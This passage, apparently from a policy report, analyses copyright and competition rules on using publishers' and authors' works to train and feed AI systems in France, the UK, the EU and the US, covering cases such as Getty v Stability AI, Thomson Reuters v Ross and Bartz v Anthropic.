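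Two other limits on the opt-out matter mainly for training. Google does not have to remove articles from models already trained on them. It also may not get around an opt-out by, for instance, paying someone else to crawl the site, but the CMA lets it use open-source datasets that contain the same articles, reasoning that these are available to everyone. Publishers objected that this would let Google ignore their opt-outs, and they are probably right about older articles that are already in such datasets.

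### France: a duty to negotiate

After most French publishers had licensed their extracts for free, the French competition authority ordered Google in April 2020 to negotiate with them in good faith. It fined Google €500 million in July 2021 for failing to comply, and in June 2022 it accepted binding commitments from Google on how it would negotiate. In March 2024 it fined Google another €250 million for breaking several of those commitments (decision 24-D-03).

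Part of that decision concerned Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. According to *Related rights*, a press release from the Autorité de la concurrence, Google had used publishers' articles to train Bard's model and to answer questions, without telling the publishers. Until Google-Extended appeared, a publisher that wanted to keep its articles out of Bard had to block Google from crawling them at all, including for Search and Google News. The authority found that by tying AI use to search display in this way, Google had obstructed publishers' ability to negotiate payment. It did not decide whether publishers have a legal right to payment for AI use. Google settled and did not contest the facts, so the authority never had to prove them against a full defence.

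The decision also shows that a company can formally comply with a duty to negotiate while giving the other side little useful information. Google had to explain how it calculated its offers, but several publishers saw the explanation only after their talks had ended. The Autorité de la concurrence found no link between the revenue data Google supplied and the sums it offered.

The dispute has since reopened. Google launched AI Overviews and AI Mode in France on 22 July 2026, and three weeks later Apig, an alliance of nearly 300 daily newspapers, asked the authority to enforce the 2022 commitments. Apig complained that Google had launched the features before any proper negotiation and that publishers could withdraw only by losing visibility (La Télé, *Les quotidiens français attaquent Google sur les résumés IA en France*, 2026). Google then said it had changed how it pays the press (Journal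 du Net, *Google annonce avoir modifié sa méthode de rémunération de la presse*, 2026). The commitments run until June 2027, and the authority can renew them once for another five years.

### The UK: controls and a ban on retaliation

In October 2025 the CMA designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to impose rules on Google's conduct there. The CMA imposed the first on 3 June 2026. Its *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to give publishers effective controls over both training and retrieval, inside and outside search. Google must also tell publishers how it uses their articles and how users respond to them in AI features. It may not penalise a publisher for opting out, for example by ranking its pages lower in ordinary search results.

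The rule covers AI output shown to people in the UK and took effect on 3 December 2026. Google has until March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from AI answers in search. It had begun to introduce parts of the controls by August, according to the CMA's summary for publishers, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026).

The rule does not require Google to pay publishers or negotiate with them. Some publishers told the CMA that AI Overviews had become too prominent for them to opt out in practice, and asked it to start work on payment terms. The CMA still expects the controls to improve publishers' bargaining position. It has promised to monitor whether they obtain fair payment and to take further measures if necessary.

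### The Commission's open investigation

In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google has abused a dominant position. The Commission's *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google* describes two concerns. The first is that Google uses publishers' articles in AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate payment, and that publishers cannot refuse without losing access to search. The second is that anyone who uploads a video to YouTube has to let Google train on it without payment, while YouTube's policies bar rival developers from doing the same. Because these creators must permit training to use the platform, a right to opt out under copyright law does not help them.

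In June 2026, Google weakened the first complaint by introducing an opt-out from AI features in search that does not affect a site's ordinary ranking. It announced the opt-out worldwide on the day of the UK order. The Commission then asked publishers whether they planned to use it and what would persuade them to (Stanciuc 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*). Their answers were due on 28 August.

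On 29 October five French publishing and digital marketing associations announced another complaint to the Commission, with evidence gathered since the French launch. Their public statement contains no traffic figures (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). The Commission has not yet made a finding against Google and has no deadline to make one, but it could fine Google up to 10% of its annual revenue. While the Commission's case is open, national authorities cannot apply EU competition rules to the same conduct, which may be why Apig relied on the 2022 commitments instead.

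### What a right to refuse needs beside it

A publisher first needs a way to refuse AI use while staying in search. Many publishers wanted the CMA to make Google run separate crawlers, so that they could block the AI crawler themselves and see what each one collected. The CMA concluded that better controls would work about as well and cost much less. Googlebot accounts for about half of all web crawling, and a second crawler on that scale would burden both Google and the sites it visits. Even with separate crawlers, Google could pass pages from its search index to its AI systems, so the CMA would have to monitor Google either way. This last argument is persuasive, because a publisher that wants to appear in search has to let Google copy its articles and then depends on Google to respect its wishes.

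A ban on retaliation removes another deterrent to refusing. PPC Land's *European Commission opens probe into Google's AI content practices* reports that Penske Media, an American publisher, alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that publishers who try to block AI use lose search traffic. But the British ban applies only to ordinary search results. A publisher that opts out still loses its place in the AI answer above them, which Google can write from other publishers' articles. PPC Land cites research in which click-through rates fell by 34.5% to 54.6% when an AI summary appeared.

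Opting out can therefore lose a newspaper money even if Google doesn't change its search ranking. In the earlier example, AI answers cost the newspaper £40,000. Suppose it opts out and Google writes the answers from rival papers instead. The newspaper's loss rises to £45,000 because it no longer gets the few clicks that came from links in those answers. It is £5,000 better off not opting out, so Google has no reason to pay it. Control over single pages may help, because a newspaper could withhold its investigations, which Google cannot immediately replace, and leave its routine news available. Publishers could also gain by refusing together, since Google would then have fewer articles to use.

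Where refusing remains too expensive, only a duty to bargain can give a publisher leverage. The French authority has needed four decisions, €750 million in fines and an independent trustee to enforce such a duty, and publishers are complaining again. The duty also doesn't change what either side is left with if the talks fail. Letting an arbitrator set the fee at that point would change this. A newspaper that expected an award of £45,000 would have no reason to accept much less, even if it could never afford to opt out. Arbitration would also turn the publisher's property rule into something close to a liability rule.

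A separate control and a ban on retaliation achieve more for training than for retrieval, because training sends a publisher no visitors. A publisher should therefore lose almost nothing by refusing training, provided that the control covers training alone, but Google-Extended also covers other uses. Even if it lost nothing by refusing, a newspaper whose archive Google has already trained on would have little leverage unless a duty to bargain also covered past use.

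## The UK: an opt-out proposed and withdrawn

The UK's new controls over Google come from competition law and apply to no other company. UK copyright law gives publishers a wider right in principle, because anyone who copies their articles in the UK for commercial AI training normally needs permission first. In December 2024 the government proposed replacing this opt-in rule with an opt-out similar to the EU's. It dropped the proposal in March 2026 and has not settled on an alternative, so the opt-in rule still applies.

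### What UK law requires now

Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a developer that downloads works to a UK server copies them and needs a licence unless an exception applies. The exception closest to AI training, which dates from 2014, lets people with lawful access mine works for non-commercial research if they acknowledge the source where practicable. Owners cannot exclude it by contract, so for them it is an immutable rule, like Article 3 in the EU.

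CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, told the UK government that the exception permits some AI training but does not cover the whole life of a model. The journal publisher RELX worried instead that someone might train a model as non-commercial research and then sell it, and asked for guidance stating that the seller would first need licences from the copyright owners. LAION's dataset raised a similar problem in Germany, where the court accepted it as research although companies could use it.

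Some developers also rely on an exception for temporary copies, which allows a browser, for example, to cache a page. The exception covers only transient or incidental copies that are essential to a technical process and have no independent economic significance. A developer that stores a training dataset for months would struggle to meet those conditions, though no UK court has ruled on the point.

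### Four options and 11,520 responses

The government's consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. It set out four options, numbered from zero.

| Option | If the owner says nothing | How to change that | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No change | The developer needs permission, with narrow exceptions | The developer obtains a licence | 10% |
| 1. Licensing in all cases | The developer needs permission, perhaps even for training abroad, and must disclose its sources | The developer obtains a licence | 81% |
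| 2. Broad exception | The developer may train on works it can lawfully access | The owner cannot object, but can restrict access | Under 3% |
| 3. Exception with opt-out | The developer may train on works it can lawfully access, and must disclose its sources | The owner objects in machine-readable form | 3% |

Options 0 and 1 have the same default but differ in how easily a developer could ignore it. Option 2 would come close to an immutable rule, since an owner could escape it only by putting works behind a paywall or blocking crawlers. The government preferred Option 3, which followed Article 4 of the EU directive, and promised to be clearer than the directive about which objections would count.

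Of the 11,520 responses, 10,110 came through an online form and 1,410 by email. Most came from owners and the creative industries. Many repeated or adapted templates that campaigners had circulated, and officials counted each one as a separate response. The 81% therefore does not measure public opinion, or even the opinion of creators in general. The count also leaves out how much each respondent stands to gain or lose, and Schwartz and Scott showed that these stakes can reverse the choice between two defaults.

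Support for option 1 is also less radical than it looks, because many of the people who chose it were content with the existing copyright rules and wanted help enforcing them, above all by making developers disclose what they had used. About nine in ten respondents, including the 10% who wanted no change, preferred to keep permission as the default. The 3% support for option 3 is harder to attribute to templates alone, because many of the developers it was meant to attract did not support it either.

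### Why neither side wanted the opt-out

Some copyright owners objected on principle. UK Music, which represents the music industry, wrote that "consent must be obtained, never assumed". Others thought the system would not work. The Creators' Rights Alliance said that an individual creator with a large body of work could not opt all of it out. Many respondents used a template to warn that small creators were the least likely to reserve their rights and the most exposed to competition from AI. Sony Music Entertainment argued that an opt-out that did not work would have the same effect as the broad exception.

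Several developers of foundation models expected the reverse. They thought someone would make objecting easy, and so many owners would then object that the exception would achieve little. OpenAI also feared having to check for new objections before every training run. The Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, favoured the broad exception because it considered this the only option that would bring the UK into line with its competitors.

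The proposal (option 3) had some supporters. Google backed a modified version with a separate exception for research, and some members of the trade body Tech UK called option 3 the "minimum bar necessary" for the UK to stay competitive.

The two sides also disagreed about what an objection should cover. Many owners wanted one objection to protect every copy of a work, wherever a developer found it, while developers wanted signals that a crawler could read at the place and time of collection. Objections are harder to apply to works with several owners, such as a recorded song, in which the composer, lyricist, performers and record producer can each hold separate rights. If the lyricist objects and the composer does not, the law needs a rule on whether a developer may train on the song. Allowing a single objection to prevent training protects the lyricist but lets her block income that the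 composer wanted.

The creators' and developers' forecasts could both come true, although they seem to contradict each other. The UK government concluded that it could not tell how many works their owners would opt out. In Lawenda's measurements, only 1.3% of sites opted out, but the most popular sites did so far more often. Suppose that large publishers own 10% of the works online but 60% of their value to developers, and that all of them object while only 2% of the other owners do. Developers may then use 88% of the works without asking, as small creators feared, but those works carry only 39% of the value, as developers feared. Such an opt-out would disappoint both sides, especially if many of the silent owners would have objected had it been easier.

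### A compromise in Parliament

While the consultation was open, the dispute reached Parliament through the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mainly about other subjects. The House of Lords voted several times for amendments by Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent peer, that would have made developers disclose which works they had used. The House of Commons rejected the amendments, and in June 2025 the Lords gave way and accepted a requirement for the government to report instead.

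The resulting Act required an economic assessment of all four options and a report on access to data, transparency, technical tools, licensing and enforcement. This compromise gave copyright owners no new rights, but it set a deadline for the government to present its evidence. The Society for Computers and Law's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) traces these requirements to the creative industries' overwhelming rejection of the opt-out. Westminster Brief records that Ian Murray, the minister for the creative industries, told MPs that the government had published its progress statement, as the Act required, on 15 December 2025.

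The government published both documents on 18 March 2026. It said it no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out, but it did not choose another option. It set aside the broad exception for the time being, decided not to change the law on models trained abroad, and did not intervene in the licensing market.

The government did offer to consider a narrower exception, perhaps for scientific research or for public-interest uses such as detecting harmful content online. It could word the exception so that developers could not rely on it to copy songs for a model that generates competing music. That would answer the creators' main complaint, and the exception would probably benefit small British firms and researchers. But one general-purpose model can both analyse papers and write songs, so the law would need a workable test of what a model is for.

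By not choosing, the government left option 0, the existing law, in force, although it had judged in 2024 that this law did not meet its aims of control for owners, access for developers and transparency. This fits the prediction that lawmakers facing strong lobbies on both sides tend to keep the default they have. There was also a reasonable case for waiting, because American courts had not yet settled what fair use allows, and a legislature can permit training later but cannot remove works from models that developers have already trained. Waiting mainly hurts small British developers that would have used an exception.

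Australia had taken a firmer position five months earlier. As the UK government noted, Australia announced in October 2025 that it would not introduce a text and data mining exception. An opt-out there would meet the same objections as the British one, and Australian owners would have no more control over training in other countries.

### An impact assessment without estimates

The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the impact assessment that accompanied the report, did not put a monetary value on any option or rank them. It mostly described the direction of each effect, but for the opt-out, officials often could not predict even that. Owners' licensing income might rise or fall, depending on how many objected and whether developers respected the objections.

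To choose a default, the government most needed to know what an objection would cost British owners, what a licence would cost and how many owners would object, but it had no estimate of any of these. In the earlier example of 1,000 works, opt-out lost £800 when an objection cost £4 and £3,000 when it cost £25. The government could only list the work that an opt-out would create for owners, such as learning how it operates, setting it up, watching for violations and enforcing it. It judged that option 3 would have the highest compliance costs for owners. About 93% of businesses in the creative industries have fewer than ten employees, so most would have no one to assign to this work.

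The assessment includes estimates, based on OECD productivity figures, that adopting AI across the economy could add £55 billion to £140 billion to UK output in 2030. Copyright law would affect only part of that gain, perhaps a small part. In a survey by the Office for National Statistics, about 1% of businesses said that copyright-related legal risks were preventing or delaying their use of AI. The UK government rightly points out that even a slight change in adoption could be worth a great deal, but this supports a particular default only if someone can show how much adoption each default would cause.

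The assessment is more useful on how much creators know about the use of their work. It cites a survey by an organisation that manages artists' rights, in which 22% of artists reported that developers had trained on their work and 63% were unsure. In a report by the Independent Society of Musicians, 99% of the creators surveyed said that someone had scraped their work without consent. The difference may come from who answered and what they were asked. Creators can also be confident that developers scrape work like theirs without knowing which company took which work, and a general suspicion is not enough to win a lawsuit.

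An opt-in rule does little to make developers ask for a licence if owners rarely find out about the copying, which explains why so many supporters of option 1 wanted disclosure. The government thought that developers could manage public summaries of their training data, but that listing every work might be unfeasible. Such summaries, like the EU's, would do little for an individual artist.

### Why training abroad weakens an opt-in

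Even with complete disclosure, British owners would have no claim under UK copyright law over copies made in another country. The UK government knew of no frontier model trained in a UK data centre, though some companies design such models in the UK. The Startup Coalition told the government that developers would train on British works whether or not the owners opted out, and that the UK would miss out on the economic benefit.

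The archive from the first section is worth £1 million to a developer, and its use in training would cost the publisher £200,000 in lost sales. If the developer cannot train anywhere without permission, splitting the difference gives a fee of £600,000. Now suppose the developer can lawfully copy the archive abroad at an extra cost of £30,000. It will then pay no more than £30,000 for a British licence. The publisher will lose £200,000 in sales either way, because the model competes with it wherever the training happens, so it is better off accepting any fee than refusing.

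Foreign law may also be uncertain. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a foreign court would award the publisher £2 million. The publisher then expects £400,000 from suing and will not license for less, while the developer will pay up to £430,000 to avoid both the lawsuit and the cost of training abroad. (Legal fees would widen the range.)

| Can the developer train without permission? | Least the publisher accepts | Most the developer pays | Fee |
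|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | £200,000 | £1,000,000 | £600,000 |
| Abroad, with no legal risk | £0 | £30,000 | £15,000 |
| Abroad, with a 20% chance of a £2 million award | £400,000 | £430,000 | £415,000 |

The UK has the same opt-in rule in all three rows, but the fee changes with the law of the country where the developer would otherwise train. American judges may therefore affect a British publisher's earnings more than the British Parliament does.

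The rule still binds developers that cannot easily move. The £30,000 in the example could be a large company's £3 million cost of training abroad, spread over 100 archives. A start-up that wanted only two archives would pay £1.5 million per archive for training abroad, more than either is worth, so it would have to buy licences or give up. Many British firms are in roughly this position. They take a model that an American company has trained and train it further on a smaller, specialised dataset (fine-tuning). If they do this in the UK, UK law applies to their copies.

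Copyright may have held back British AI less than its decline suggests. The UK's share of the world's "notable" models fell from about 11% in 2010–14 to 3% in 2020–24 and to zero in 2025, according to figures in the impact assessment. But commercial developers needed permission to copy works in the UK throughout that time, so a change in the law cannot explain the fall. Getting permission may have become a heavier burden as models came to need far more data, but so did paying for electricity and computing power. About a third of British AI start-ups are reportedly considering a move abroad. Over a quarter of those firms mention funding and access to a larger market, and just over a tenth mention regulation of any kind.

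British copyright owners do sell licences to developers that train abroad. The UK government counted about 14 major deals in 2024 in which the content provider had a British parent company, each with one of four American AI companies. Most seem to cover private archives or material behind paywalls. Owners can sell access to such material under any default rule because crawlers cannot reach it. An illustrator whose drawings are openly available online would have to rely entirely on UK law, which does not apply where the training takes place.

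### Getty Images v Stability AI

The picture agency Getty Images ran into this problem when it sued Stability AI, a London company, over the image model Stable Diffusion. The case was the first British lawsuit over generative AI training to reach judgment. The trial judge, Joanna Smith, described a dispute between "two warring factions", the creative industries and the AI industry. Many in both industries expected her to decide whether training without permission infringes UK copyright.

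The judge never had to rule on training under UK law, because Getty dropped its main copyright claim at the end of the trial in June 2025. Travers Smith's *A limited win for the AI industry* explains that Getty had too little evidence that anyone had trained the model in the UK. By then Getty accepted that it had no such evidence at all, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. It also gave up its claim about the model's output, and its database claim failed with the others. Stability AI, though based in London, avoided a ruling on training because the copying had apparently happened elsewhere.

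Getty was left with a claim for secondary infringement. UK law forbids people to import, possess or deal in an "infringing copy" of a work in the course of business if they know, or have reason to believe, that it is infringing. The rule stops a trader from printing pirated books in a country that allows it and shipping them to Britain. An article made abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because training it in the UK without a licence would have been unlawful.

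In her judgment of 4 November 2025, Smith accepted part of the argument, holding that an "article" need not be a physical object. A model could therefore qualify in principle, even if its developer had trained it abroad. But an infringing copy must contain or reproduce a copy of the work, and no evidence showed that Stable Diffusion did. On her reading, a model that contains no such copy is not an infringing copy, even if its developer used unlawful copies to train it.

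If training leaves no copy in the weights, a developer can do all its copying in a permissive country, bring only the finished model to the UK and owe British owners nothing under copyright law. An owner can still win by proving that a model has memorised her work, but most works influence a model only slightly, and she would have to find the evidence herself.

Smith allowed Getty to appeal. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that she considered the meaning of "infringing copy" "novel and important" for AI models and thought it might affect other intangible products such as software. The case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. A victory for Getty there would greatly extend the opt-in rule. A company that imported a model into the UK, or a British business that ran one on its own computers,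 could be liable for unlicensed training abroad if it had reason to know how the developer had trained the model. A developer that kept its model on foreign servers and let British customers use it remotely might still argue that it had imported nothing.

The appeal does not cover the claims that Getty withdrew. Montagnon notes in *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* that the judge had wording added to her order to make clear that she had not decided them. British lawyers widely assume that commercial training in the UK needs a licence, but no judgment has yet applied that rule to a generative model.

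Getty is also suing in the United States, where it alleges the training took place. It voluntarily ended its first case in Delaware and filed again in the Northern District of California, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. A large picture agency can afford to sue a developer abroad, but an individual photographer in the UK usually cannot. She could therefore enforce a UK opt-in rule only against a developer that copied her pictures in the UK.

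### Applying UK rules to imported models

Parliament could reach the same result as a victory for Getty by passing option 1 in its strictest form. A company could then offer a model in the UK only if it had trained the model as UK copyright law requires, wherever the training took place. Several copyright owners proposed doing this through regulation, as the EU's AI Act does with its duty to respect objections. But the British rule would be much more demanding, because it would require a licence for every protected work, not only those whose owners had objected.

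A developer would compare the cost of those licences with what it earns in the UK. If it earned £200 million there and the licences cost £50 million, it would probably pay. If they cost £300 million, it would do better to withdraw. British users would then lose the model, and owners would receive no fee while the company kept training on their works abroad. The UK government had little evidence on either sum, but it took the risk of withdrawal seriously enough to leave the law unchanged. It cited Meta's 2024 decision not to release a Llama model in the EU, which Meta blamed on unpredictable regulation. It also acknowledged that developers had not withdrawn from the EU over the AI Act's transparency rules, which suggests that the UK could require some disclosure without losing access to leading models.

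The effect of a British opt-out would also have depended on the law elsewhere. If developers could keep training freely in the United States, few would move to the UK to use an exception, and British copyright owners would lose little more than they already had. If American courts came to require licences, the same exception would make the UK one of the more permissive places to train and could take away income that owners were just beginning to earn. In March 2026, the government could not know which of these situations it would be legislating for.

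### Since the March report

The government has since moved slowly. Phelan's parliamentary petition, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a law requiring developers to disclose the works they train on, in enough detail for creators to find their own. It passed 10,000 signatures, which obliged the government to reply. In its reply of 27 August 2026, the government neither accepted nor rejected the proposal. It said it was considering what creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide, as part of a review of how creators can control their work online. It also repeated that it would not change copyright law unless it was confident the changes were workable and would support both industries and the wider economy.

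That test is hard to meet because the two industries want opposite things. Almost any new default would make one of them worse off, so the test favours the existing default. A disclosure duty is more likely to pass, since technology companies told the government that they supported transparency as long as disclosures stayed high-level and industry took the lead.

The reply came from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science & Trade, but Murray is in the culture department. On 13 October the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee wrote to Murray to ask which minister and department were in charge of AI and copyright after a government reorganisation. Its chair, Caroline Dinenage, had told the authors' rights organisation ALCS in September that the depth and breadth of creators' concerns were "striking" (*If authors can’t make a living, we will all be poorer*, 2026).

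Dinenage asked five more questions in the letter, the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *AI and copyright* (2026), and requested answers by 30 October. She asked about a consultation on digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's voice or appearance) that the government had planned for the summer, and about a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content that was due to produce an interim report in the autumn. She also asked how ministers were representing creators in the government's AI strategy and how they were supporting collective licences for smaller creators. Finally, she asked when the government would publish its review of creators' control over their work. The government's decision about a disclosure duty depends on that review.

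## The United States: fair use decided after the copying

Most of the AI training that British copyright owners cannot control takes place in the United States, where Congress has passed no exception for text and data mining. A developer that copies works there without permission infringes copyright unless it has a defence. Developers rely on fair use, and a court rules on that defence only after the copying, often years later.

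### Four factors and an unusual default

The US Copyright Act requires courts to weigh four factors when deciding whether a use is fair. The first is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new or serves a different purpose from the original. The second factor is the nature of the work, since a novel gets more protection than a list of facts. The third is how much of the work the user took, and the fourth is how the use affects the market for the work or its value. No formula combines the four, and judges often disagree about the result.

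Fair use is a strange default rule because nobody in the United States knows whether copying is allowed when an owner has said nothing until a court rules, and the ruling may depend on evidence about one product and one group of works. In Germany or the UK, a lawyer can usually answer that question before anyone copies the work.

The owner also cannot change the default by objecting. The rap group 2 Live Crew asked for permission to parody "Oh, Pretty Woman", was refused and released its version anyway. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that the refusal did not count against the group's fair use defence. Objections in robots.txt files have had no more legal effect so far. In the litigation against OpenAI, Judge Sidney Stein compared the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, and held that it does not control access as defined by the US law against bypassing digital locks.

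In Ayres's terms, US law gives the owner no altering rule, because no form of words is sufficient to remove the developer's fair use defence. An objection can still help indirectly, because an owner who sells training licences and refuses permission to everyone else has some evidence of a market that unlicensed copying would harm.

### Who pays to find out

Louis Kaplow, a Harvard legal economist, argued in 1992 that a clear rule takes more work to write than an open standard, because lawmakers have to collect the facts in advance. A standard takes more work to apply, because the parties and the judge have to collect the facts again in each case. A rule therefore takes less work overall when the same situation keeps recurring, and the question of whether a developer may train on a given work comes up very often.

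The argument for a standard is that lawmakers may know too little to write a good rule. The EU adopted its opt-out before generative AI was a commercial product, and the UK government could not estimate the effects of any of its four options. An American judge can examine how a particular model affects the sales of particular books. But the judge sees only the evidence that the parties pay to produce. In a case about market harm, that may include economists' studies and records of millions of chatbot answers.

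A well-funded developer can train and sell its models while a fair use case goes on. A copyright owner who wins after five years may get damages, but the developer will already have trained the model on her work. A start-up with little money may not survive the wait, even if its defence is good.

### Ross: copying to build a competitor

The legal research company Ross Intelligence was such a start-up. Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded it to build a search engine that would answer plain questions with passages from judges' opinions. Nobody owns those opinions, but the editors of Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, add headnotes they write themselves, which are short statements of the points of law in each case.

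Ross asked for a licence and was refused, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a law firm's account of the appeal. Ross then hired a contractor to write roughly 25,000 training memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The drafters based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. The finished search engine did not show users any headnotes.

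Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, first left fair use to a jury, then changed his mind and in February 2025 ruled against Ross over 2,243 headnotes. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, he found that purpose and market harm favoured Thomson Reuters, while the nature of the work and the amount used favoured Ross but mattered less. He counted two kinds of market harm, which Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) describes as harm to Westlaw's research business and harm to its right to sell data for training.

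The second kind was controversial. Ross argued that there was no market for training on headnotes because no other company had ever done it. Thomson Reuters answered that Ross had paid a third party after failing to get a licence, so the material had a price. The copyright scholar Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, found little explanation of why Ross's copying differed from the copying that courts had allowed for Google Books and plagiarism detection. The closest he found was that Ross, like Westlaw, retrieved opinions for its users.

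On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling. In the court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Her reasons were that Ross had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and meant to compete directly. Ross had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

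It is uncertain how much this matters for chatbots. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that Ross's system was not generative AI. Copyright lawyers still expect litigants in other AI cases to test the court's reasoning almost at once. Ross wanted to replace one specific product, Westlaw, and few novelists face a developer with that kind of aim. A news publisher is closer to Westlaw's position if its articles feed a chatbot that answers questions about the news.

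Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (quoted in Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The company stopped operating in early 2021 because it could not raise money while the lawsuit was pending, so any win would come more than five years too late to help the business.

### Bartz and Kadrey: two judges, two days

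In June 2025 two judges of the same federal court in California ruled on training with books. Both found for the developer on training, but for different reasons.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the training of Claude. Anthropic had downloaded about seven million files from two pirate collections, LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Judge William Alsup held that training was fair use, as was scanning the books the company had paid for, but that keeping the pirated copies in a permanent central library was not.

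Alsup gave little weight to the authors' arguments about market harm. They argued that training would lead to many competing books, and he replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well does too. They also argued that they had lost licence fees, but he held that copyright law does not entitle authors to a market in training licences.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled on thirteen authors' claim over Meta's Llama models. Meta, too, had used pirate collections. It had first approached publishers about licences, but learned that individual authors generally held the rights it needed and that no organisation could license those rights collectively. High transaction costs had thus blocked the deals before any court was involved.

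Chhabria rejected the claim for lost licence fees as circular. A developer owes the copyright owner a fee only if training is not fair use, so counting the unpaid fee as harm assumes the answer to the question the court is supposed to decide.

Chhabria took the threat from competing books far more seriously than Alsup did, and criticised Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren. A model lets one person produce countless books with little effort. Even if none of them copies a protected sentence, they could dilute the market for genres such as romance or spy novels. Chhabria thought this argument would often defeat a fair use defence. Meta won because the thirteen authors suing it had barely raised the argument and had no useful evidence for it.

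| Case | Was training fair use? | Lost licence fees | Harm from competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ross*, trial court, 2025 | No | Counted | Counted: a direct rival to Westlaw |
| *Bartz*, 2025 | Yes, but keeping a pirated library was not | Not counted | Not counted |
| *Kadrey*, 2025 | Yes, on the evidence presented | Not counted, as circular | Would count, but the authors did not prove it |

The circularity objection is logically correct but weaker than Chhabria suggested, because courts have long had a way to limit the problem. In a 1994 case about Texaco scientists who photocopied journal articles, the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit counted lost fees only where the licensing market was "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". This test depends on facts outside the lawsuit, so a court can treat lost fees as harm to a publisher that already sells training licences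 and ignore them for an owner whose work no one would ever license.

Dilution is hard to prove. A romance novelist would have to show how many romances would have sold without AI books, and then how much of the drop in sales was due to training on copyrighted works, because a model trained only on public-domain novels might also have produced romances. Few individual novelists could pay for such a study.

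### The Copyright Office's 2025 report

On 9 May 2025, a few weeks before those rulings, the U.S. Copyright Office published an advance version of its own analysis. It predicted that some training would be fair use and some would not. It considered research with no competing output most likely to qualify, and least likely a commercial developer's copying of vast numbers of works, especially from pirate sources, to produce content that competes with them. The Office accepted that dilution can count as market harm, but acknowledged that the idea was new. It also counted lost licence fees as harm where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop.

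The Office favored opt-in as the default because it considered a duty to opt out inconsistent with the principle that uses covered by copyright need consent. But it advised Congress not to intervene yet and to let the licensing market grow, so it too left the matter to the courts.

The report does not bind judges, and its political support was weak from the start. President Trump dismissed the head of the Copyright Office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after it appeared. The US government has since filed a brief supporting fair use in the OpenAI litigation.

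### Where the law stands in December 2026

The next important ruling will probably come from Judge Stein in New York. He is handling a dozen cases that a judicial panel combined in April 2025, including those of the Authors Guild and *The New York Times* against OpenAI. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, including film-makers, library associations, technology investors and members of Congress. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers in the litigation assert rights in 10.8 million works. Several of the briefs attack the dilution theory.

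Appeals from Stein's court go to the Second Circuit, where the Texaco decision is still good law, so the publishers' existing licence deals could count for more there than in California. A Second Circuit ruling would not bind courts in California, where many developers are based. Only the Supreme Court or Congress can settle the question nationally.

Owners keep suing. Harfield (2026), writing for an alliance of copyright owners in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new AI cases that month.

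### What the Bartz settlement paid for

Anthropic had won on training but still faced a trial over the pirated library. US law lets owners of registered works choose statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. These normally start at $750 a work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the 482,460 books in the case, damages could have ranged from about $362 million to $72 billion. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 a book.

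Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, approved the deal on 20 July 2026. She wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) that success at trial was not assured and that a loss would have left the authors with nothing. By April, claimants had come forward for 440,490 books, 91.3% of the list. Owners of only 1,802 works had validly opted out.

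According to a calculation published in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), each claimed book should receive about $3,127 after lawyers' fees and other costs. The judge cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they requested to $101.6 million.

The sum compensates for piracy, so it is little evidence of what a training licence would cost. An author whose book Anthropic bought and scanned gets nothing, because Alsup held that use to be fair. Claimants give up their claims over past downloading and training, but they keep any claims over Claude's output and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

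### How the settlement found the owners

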